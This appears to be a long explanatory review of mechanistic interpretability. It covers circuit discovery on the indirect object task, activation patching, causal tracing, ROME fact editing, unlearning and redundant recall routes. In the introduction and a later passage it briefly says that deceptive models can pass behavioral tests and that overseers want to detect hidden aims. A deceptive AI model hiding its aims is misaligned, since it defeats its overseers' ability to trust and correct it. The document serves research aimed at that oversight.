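# Does circuit analysis of self-contained tasks carry over to behavior that depends on stored knowledge?

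## How circuits are found when every fact is in the prompt

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Developers specify only the process by which a language model learns. What it learns is stored in its weights, millions or billions of numbers whose meaning nobody can read directly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people know about how they do it. They think this gap matters for safety because behavioral tests can miss a deceptive model. A central product of the field is the *circuit*, a small set of connected model components said to produce a given behavior.

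Researchers developed circuit analysis largely on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". A reader can work this out without knowing either person, because both names are in the prompt and only John's is repeated. By contrast, the prompt "The capital of France is" does not contain "Paris", so a model that completes it correctly must have learned the answer in training.

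A *self-contained task* is one whose prompt holds every fact needed for the answer, so the model only has to find, compare or copy. *Knowledge-dependent behavior* needs information that is stored in the weights during training and missing from the prompt. People who oversee AI systems care mostly about knowledge-dependent behavior, such as what a model recalls, what it treats as true, and whether it is hiding something. Circuit analysis of self-contained tasks would be much more useful to them if it carried over to this behavior, but that isn't guaranteed.

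### The parts of the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the *residual stream*, at each token's position. Every component reads from this vector and adds its output to it. By the last layer, the vector is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the components' outputs, so it makes sense to ask how much any single component contributed.

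Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the writing. An *attention head* moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. It forms a "query" at the position it writes to and a "key" at each position it could read from. Where the query and key match well, attention is high, and the head copies a transformed version of the information there (the "value") to the position it writes to. Researchers can inspect the attention pattern, a table of which positions draw on which. An *MLP layer* uses hidden units called neurons to transform the information at each position, without access to the other positions.

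At the final position, the model converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. A logit difference of 0 between "Mary" and "John" means they are equally likely, and a difference of 3.56 in favor of "Mary" means "Mary" is about 35 times as likely.

### Swapping and removing parts

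The basic experiment, *activation patching*, replaces an internal value in one run with the value from another run to see how the output changes. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe its three runs in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. A clean run on the original prompt records all the internal values. A corrupted run uses a modified prompt that lacks the information the task depends on, for instance the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that nobody is the obvious recipient of the drink. In the patched run, the experimenter repeats one of these runs with one component's value replaced by its value from the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, and putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

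The method depends on how well the two prompts match. Much of the model's processing of a sentence about Mary and John is unrelated to who gets the drink, such as recognizing English, parsing a subordinate clause, and predicting a name after "to". If the corrupted prompt differs only in the names, this processing is the same in both runs and cancels out when they are compared.

*Ablation* is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over a set of prompts. Averages tend to give cleaner results, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual average as a constant. The choice of prompts also matters, because an average over sentences in which a name always appears twice still contains the information that a name appears twice.

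With ablation in hand, researchers can test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the task still works. *Faithfulness* is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behavior on the task. Papers compute it in slightly different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the now common normalized form

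$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with the circuit's components ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model and 0 means it does no better than the ablated baseline. Scores above 1 are possible, and they are a bad sign: the circuit is then doing something the model does not do.

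The parts of a circuit can be smaller than whole heads and layers. Early work on single neurons found some that responded to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a *sparse feature*, a direction in activation space that is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. Many later circuits are built from these features. Researchers now dispute whether sparse autoencoders were necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built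 from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

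### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit for a self-contained task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the person who receives the drink. GPT-2 small was modest in size even in 2022, with 124 million parameters in 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. To the researchers' knowledge, the study was the largest attempt up to then to trace a natural behavior through a real language model from input to output, and much later work uses it as a test bed.

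Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in single-token names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model's mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49 percent, because the model might also continue with "the" or "his". The logit difference measures only the model's preference between the two names, not how it comes to expect a name.

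A model could solve the task by finding all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discarding any that occur more than once, and outputting the name that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes, carry out roughly this procedure. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
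| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, which yields the same pointer by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
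| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend like name movers, but lower the score of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little normally; take over when the name movers are gone |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output, using a refinement of patching they call path patching. Ordinary patching combines a head's direct effect on a target with its effects through other heads. To isolate the direct effect, they replace the head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names and hold every other head's output at its value from the original prompt. They recompute only the MLP layers and normalization steps in between, and record the input the target would receive. In a final run, they feed the target this recorded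 input and measure the change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs.

With the logits as the target, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise. The first three heads, called name movers, put an average attention of 0.59 on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 percent of samples, against less than 20 percent for an average head. They then took the name movers' queries as the target and found the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing the inputs to those heads led to the duplicate token and induction heads, and from there to the previous token heads.

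Earlier work had found that induction heads continue repeated text by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In this circuit, the same heads point at the earlier "John", and nothing copies the word after it to the output. A head's established function on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence about its function on another. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads that had contributed little before now did the copying.

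The S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal that reduces their attention to "John". That signal could identify the name itself or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested this with donor prompts that differ from the originals only in the order of the first two names, such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". "John" is still the repeated name, and "Mary" is still the right answer. They ran the original prompts, replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their values from the donors, and let everything downstream recompute. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had a higher logit than "Mary" on average. This happened because the donor signal marked the first name position as the one to avoid, and "Mary" holds that position in the original prompt.

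Donors with unrelated names in unchanged positions did less damage, bringing the figure down to 2.45. Donors in which Mary is the one giving the drink reverse both the name and the position, and they produced −3.16, nearly a mirror image of normal behavior. A plain sum fits all six combinations the study tried:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. Similarly, $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted name. The mean error is about 7 percent of the baseline. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name, which seems hard to learn from attention patterns alone.

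### How good the account is

To test faithfulness, one of three criteria for their circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit's mean logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87 percent of the performance. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because all the MLP layers were left running and a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, was about as faithful as the one with 26.

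*Completeness* is a harder standard. If the circuit $C$ contains everything the model $M$ uses, then deleting any subset $K$ of the circuit's heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally, so $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small, where $F$ is the mean logit difference. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search for subsets with large gaps found some where it reached 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The model evidently has other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

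*Minimality* requires that for every head in the circuit, there is some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Removing head 7.9 after the other S-inhibition heads lowered the circuit's score from 0.92 to 0.24, while removing backup head 11.9 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

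Later work gives more reason to doubt the circuit's reported faithfulness score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) studied this circuit and found the score highly sensitive to the ablation method. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. Makou and colleagues measured the effect of such a choice on a different copying task in five small research models. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections the search had picked, inflated a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They also extracted 75 circuits for that task and found that circuits with different connections did the same computation, so the circuit reported for a task may be one of many equally good ones.

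### Why researchers like such tasks, and what a stored answer takes away

Even this easy case has caused trouble, which makes it clear why easy cases appeal to researchers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of GPT-2 small on the same task, chose it because the answer is a single token that is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier results are available for comparison. Self-contained tasks in general have matched prompts that are easy to produce, answers that are certain, and copying that is visible in attention patterns. They also let researchers leave the MLP layers unexplained.

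Even this task depends on the MLP layers. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first left GPT-2 small still good at the task, but ablating all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues could still set the MLP layers aside because only attention heads move information between positions, and the task mostly requires moving a name from one position to another.

Matched prompts still partly work for "The capital of France is". A researcher can pair it with "The capital of Italy is" and patch activations between the two runs. This can show how information about the country travels and where something related to Paris first appears in the residual stream. But both runs use the same weights, so the stored link between France and Paris is present in both, and patching activations can't swap it.

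Certainty about the answer is harder to keep when a task depends on stored knowledge. The sentence determines who gets the drink, but a model may never have learned a given capital, or may have learned it wrong, so experimenters first have to select facts that the model gets right. When they study a model's beliefs or concealed aims, they may have no known answer to check against unless someone planted the belief or aim on purpose.

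When a prompt contains "France" but not "Paris", attention can link the last position to "France", but no head can copy "Paris" from the prompt. Some component has to turn "France" into "Paris". Much factual recall appears to depend on MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left unexplained, so these layers become the part of the model that most needs explaining.

Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task with two cues. Under one cue, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt; under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six of the trained models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit search found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This experiment was a control, meant to show that their tests could detect two mechanisms where two exist,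 and it does not show how large language models divide the work. It does show that one small network can use different components for copying and remembering even when the form of the question barely changes.

### Changing the wording

Before asking whether a circuit extends to stored knowledge, one can ask whether it still works when the wording of its own task changes. The procedure attributed to the indirect object circuit discards repeated names, so it cannot choose between two names that are both repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this case by inserting "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the sentence (the DoubleIO variant), and then "Mary sat on a bench" as well (TripleIO). They ran 200 prompts of each type through the full model and through the original circuit.

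| Measure | Original prompts | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Logit difference, original circuit | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Circuit divided by model | 0.90 | 1.29 | 2.59 |

On DoubleIO, the full model got worse but still chose "Mary" about 89 percent of the time. The circuit should have failed, but its performance barely dropped and exceeded that of the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. In the original circuit, the only path into the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John", because no other path mattered on the original prompts. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the path from the repeated "Mary". The circuit can then detect only that "John" is repeated, so it suppresses "John" every time and always answers correctly. S-inhibition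 head 8.6 splits its attention about evenly between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John" in the full model, but strongly favors "John" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call the effect "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject.

They then ran the path patching search again on each variant and found the same 26 heads. Both circuits keep all 110 of the original connections. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 from the repeated "Mary" and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, so the overlap in connections is 92 and 85 percent, respectively. With these additions, the circuits recover a little under 80 percent of the model's logit difference. How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. Previous token head 2.2 favors whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

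Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, but the three-step procedure, the part a person could understand and reason with, did not generalize, because the model succeeds on prompts where the procedure gives no answer.

A finer-grained method finds variation even among the original templates. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for every prompt, recording both the components involved and the low-dimensional signals that pass between them. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two clean clusters according to whether the recipient or the giver comes first in the opening clause. Name mover 9.9 appears in both clusters, but the signals that direct its attention are quite different. When the recipient comes second, four heads tag that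 name with a feature that another language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". That feature cannot pick out the recipient when the recipient comes first, and the circuit then relies on vaguer structural cues. Franco and colleagues treat these labels as suggestive. In Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size, the clusters follow the surface wording of the template instead of the order of the names.

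Rai and colleagues ran a stricter test. They wrote seven variants of the indirect object task, changing the syntax, the number of people or the kind of label (such as single letters in place of names). They used an automated method to find a circuit for each variant, then measured each circuit's faithfulness on related variants without modifying the circuit. They tested 21 pairs of variants across three models. In 3 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts; in 14, only one did; and in 4, neither did. In GPT-2 small, the model Wang and colleagues studied, none of the seven pairs transferred both ways.

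This result is compatible with that of Nainani and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit in each variant and found the same heads each time. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5 percent of connections from one variant and tested whether those sufficed for another. A circuit can fail that test because it lacks a few connections. The original indirect object circuit, for example, would have needed ten more to match the model on DoubleIO. The arbitrariness that Makou and colleagues describe, in which different-looking circuits do the same job, cannot explain the failures, because Rai and colleagues tested whether the circuits worked and not only whether they looked alike. GPT-2 small probably uses the same set of heads for the task and connects them differently depending on the sentence. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects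 in Transformers* (2026) reviews such results and cautions against presuming either reuse or failure in a new setting.

Rai and colleagues merged arithmetic prompts with prompts about which object is in which box, then searched for a single circuit for both tasks. The circuit's faithfulness score was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Most of the merged circuit's connections came from one or the other of these separate circuits. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism, because the circuit can combine two.

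### Three meanings of transfer

"Does it carry over?" has already had different answers for the same 26 heads, depending on what "it" is. Three meanings need keeping apart.

*Transfer of components* means that the parts found on one task do the same job on another. Name mover 9.9 transfers because it copies the recipient's name whichever order the names come in, but the signals that direct it do not transfer. Counting overlap alone can mislead, because induction heads appear in both the indirect object circuit and the continuation of repeated text but play a different role in each. A related property is *specificity*, which means that removing a task's circuit harms that task more than it harms others. Wang and colleagues did not test for specificity, which matters because a set of heads that every task needs would overlap with every circuit without explaining much about any of them.

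*Transfer of method* means that the same procedure, rerun on the new task, yields an account that passes the same tests, even if the components are entirely different. Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching search on their variants and got reasonably faithful circuits, so the method transferred. It would have transferred even if the search had returned 26 other heads. For stored knowledge, this is the more realistic hope, because there is little reason to expect name movers to produce "Paris".

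*Transfer of use* means that the resulting account lets people predict, change or detect the new behavior. This meaning matters most to an overseer, and it does not follow from the other two meanings. The indirect object circuit has had one modest use. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the model relies on detecting a repeated name, so they predicted that an extra sentence repeating the recipient would confuse it. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra sentence repeating the giver instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. They concede that anyone could have found such examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

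## Locating a stored fact, and the test of editing it

Researchers usually write a stored fact, such as the one that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of", as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being located in) and an object (Seattle). They then ask which components produce the object from the subject and relation.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) adapted activation patching to stored facts and called the method *causal tracing*. The experimenter corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the initial encodings of the subject's tokens. In a prompt about the Space Needle's location, the remaining words still indicate that the answer is a city, but the noise obscures which landmark the prompt is about. When Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced this example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*,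 the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

The patched run keeps the noise but puts back one clean value, at one position $t$ and one layer $\ell$. The effect of that value is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{effect}(t,\ell) = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, clean value at } t,\ell) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Repeating this for every position $t$ and layer $\ell$ gives a grid of effects. For MLP and attention outputs, experimenters usually restore several neighboring layers at once (ten in the Space Needle example), so each value in the grid reflects the combined effect of those layers.

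Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the answer has to be there by then. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6.

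They also restored values at this token while holding its later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, which suggests that those layers work through the MLP layers above them. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not have a comparable effect.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers take in an encoding of the subject and output memorized properties of it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. Tracing alone can't establish this because, like all activation patching, it doesn't change the weights.

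### Rewriting the fact

To test the weights directly, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP layer turns its input into a vector of neuron activations, $k$, then multiplies $k$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get its output. Meng and colleagues treated $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is a key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ is a value that holds what the model has learned about it.

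Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME gets the key $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token over a set of short random lead-in texts. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the weights:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

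Multiplying out gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the layer now returns the new value for the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues estimated the matrix $C$ from Wikipedia text. It records which keys commonly occur, so that the edit changes the layer's outputs for those keys little.

They tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements, each with paraphrases and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers the edit should not change. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show the percentage of cases in which the new answer was more likely than the old one, and the third shows the percentage in which the true answer remained more likely for similar subjects.

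| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, a claim that was not part of the edit. However, each edit works in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, which is odd if the weights hold something like a single belief about the tower.

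Edits generalized best at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the site identified by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they had found where the facts are stored.

### From the subject to the end of the sentence

Even if the MLP layers supply the fact, the answer must still move from the subject to the last position. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this movement in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple", they found three steps.

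The early MLP layers first add related information to the model's representation of the subject. Geva and colleagues converted the residual stream at the last subject token into a ranking of vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark", none of which was the requested answer. Switching off ten early MLP layers at that position cut the share by about 88 percent, but switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

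Information about the relation then reaches the last position, followed by information about the subject. Geva and colleagues showed this order by blocking attention from the last position to selected words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, in earlier layers.

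In the third step, attention heads extract the requested attribute. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top word. For MLP outputs at the last position, the figure was 31.3 percent.

This last step resembles what the name movers do in the indirect object circuit. In both cases, heads at the last position attend to an earlier name and write the answer, and what they fetch depends on the information that has already reached that position. But a name mover writes the name it attends to, whereas a head attending to "Beats Music" has to write "Apple". The head doesn't simply copy an answer that the MLP layers have prepared, either, since the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words readable at the subject when extraction occurred. In 30.2 percent of GPT-2 XL's extractions and 39.3 percent of GPT-J's, the weights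 of at least one attention head linked the subject to the answer. The route found in copying therefore carries over, but the heads at the end of it seem to store facts as well as move them.

Later work complicates this account for facts that change over time. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two parallel routes in four models. In one, the year in the prompt changes the representation of the subject before heads read from it. In the other, the last position reads the year directly, and the MLP layers at that position promote the answer that fits that year. The models use both routes on most prompts, and the contributions add up.

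How recall is divided between MLP and attention layers may also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-type models but found recall more concentrated in attention in models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family. This is hard to reconcile with *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which traced facts in pairs of ordinary and diffusion models, including one pair built on Qwen2.5. (A diffusion model fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right.) It found that early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token were decisive in both models of each pair.

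Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, question whether layers steadily enrich anything. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution to the residual stream partly reversed the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated contributions and −1 exact opposites. What one layer writes about a subject may therefore not survive the next layer. They measured this on general text, not specifically on factual recall. They found no such effect in GPT-2, so the result does not undermine what Geva and colleagues saw there. But it is a reason not to assume that newer models behave the same way as GPT-2.

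### Does tracing find the layer to edit?

Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared them only after averaging over many facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside 4 to 9, the range where ROME and its successor MEMIT edit successfully. They then used ROME to rewrite each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

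Edits did not work better where tracing had found a larger effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures somewhat overstate the case against tracing. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning and four other editing goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 points of the remainder. The clearest positive relationship came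 from a contrived goal, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, as in tracing. The main result also held on paraphrases, in GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset.

In Hase and colleagues' view, tracing finds where a run carries information about the fact, and the best place to intervene is a separate question. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, which on average is a better place to edit than other tokens. They tentatively explain their result by suggesting that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. This is close to the original conjecture of Meng and colleagues, who never predicted that each fact would have its own best layer within the middle range. The result is stronger evidence against tracing a fact to decide where to edit it than against the claim that middle MLP layers matter.

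If edits succeed where tracing finds little, a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact is stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) adapts alignment training to find the best possible edit at a given location. In its example, the usual editing evidence for a location looked strong, yet the best edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model.

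Work from 2026 suggests that tracing is more reliable for finding regions than single layers. The study of diffusion models also tried edits at different positions and layers, and the best ones were in the region that tracing had identified. Results for single layers are unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three wordings and got a different layer each time. Tracing identified layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only three prompts, but a method for finding where one fact is stored should not be this sensitive to wording.

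Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit, but they usually choose a band of layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the original tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and chose layers 3 to 10. *Moir* (2026) chose a six-layer band for each of six models and found recall most concentrated in Qwen3 and most spread out in OLMo2. A band that wide locates any particular fact less precisely than a single layer would.

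Perhaps researchers should look for entities rather than individual facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to the same person or thing across questions about its different attributes. It found that a few neurons in early layers often act as an access point to everything the model has stored about that entity, though not for every entity.

### Erasing knowledge

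Overseers may care more about removing knowledge than about editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. *Unlearning* methods try to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon, without damaging the rest. Localization would help if it showed which weights to change.

The best-known defense of this idea is *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the method uses probes or path patching to find the components that look up a fact, then fine-tunes only those. Causal tracing instead searches for any value that restores the answer, wherever the lookup happened. So even where tracing fails, a more detailed account of the mechanism might still do better.

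Localization methods are hard to score because nobody knows where a normally trained model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one method against another only measures whether the two agree. It therefore fixes the storage location before the model sees the data, so that later methods can be checked against a known location. It also interprets earlier studies, including that of Hase and colleagues, as showing that success at unlearning and editing does not depend causally on targeting the weights that localization identifies.

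The main obstacle to editing a stored fact may be its overlap with other knowledge, rather than the difficulty of locating it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested three unlearning algorithms on the same data and varied only the model. Under all three, models whose internal representations overlapped less lost the targeted knowledge with less harm to the rest. If two pieces of knowledge share the same weights, finding those weights is not enough to remove one piece without damaging the other.

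### Backup routes

The indirect object circuit had backup heads that took over when researchers removed the name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behavior in factual recall. The researchers studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 CounterFact prompts and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The *total effect* is how much the logit falls when researchers replace that output with values from other prompts and let later layers respond.

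For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also disrupt whatever depends on that layer. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that had been raising it was gone. These compensating changes were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

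An ablation can make an important component look minor. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal. Automated circuit searches can therefore discard important components, because they drop whatever seems not to matter when removed. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so the behavior must have another cause in that model.

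McGrath and colleagues looked only at the last position. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found redundancy at the subject, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze the representation of "Angela Merkel" without changing the answer, "German". On average this was about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. They then looked for earlier layers that the name could skip, replacing the values in the skipped layers with values from the same sentence about Bill Gates so that those layers could contribute nothing about Merkel.

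The name nearly always had to pass through several layers. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of the routes skipped at least one layer, but in Llama only 33.1 percent did, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better. When Hochman and colleagues extended the search into deeper layers, they found a second working route for about 80 percent of facts in both models. They concede that the models may never normally use these second routes.

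They suggest this explains Hase and colleagues' result. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit can succeed by changing any one of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. That seems plausible, although they did not test it by editing.

### Circuits for stored facts

Barez and colleagues describe localization as a standard first step that must be followed by finer-grained analysis, such as circuit discovery, to explain a mechanism. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did such an analysis in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*. They contrast their prompts, such as "The official language of France is", with copying tasks like indirect object identification.

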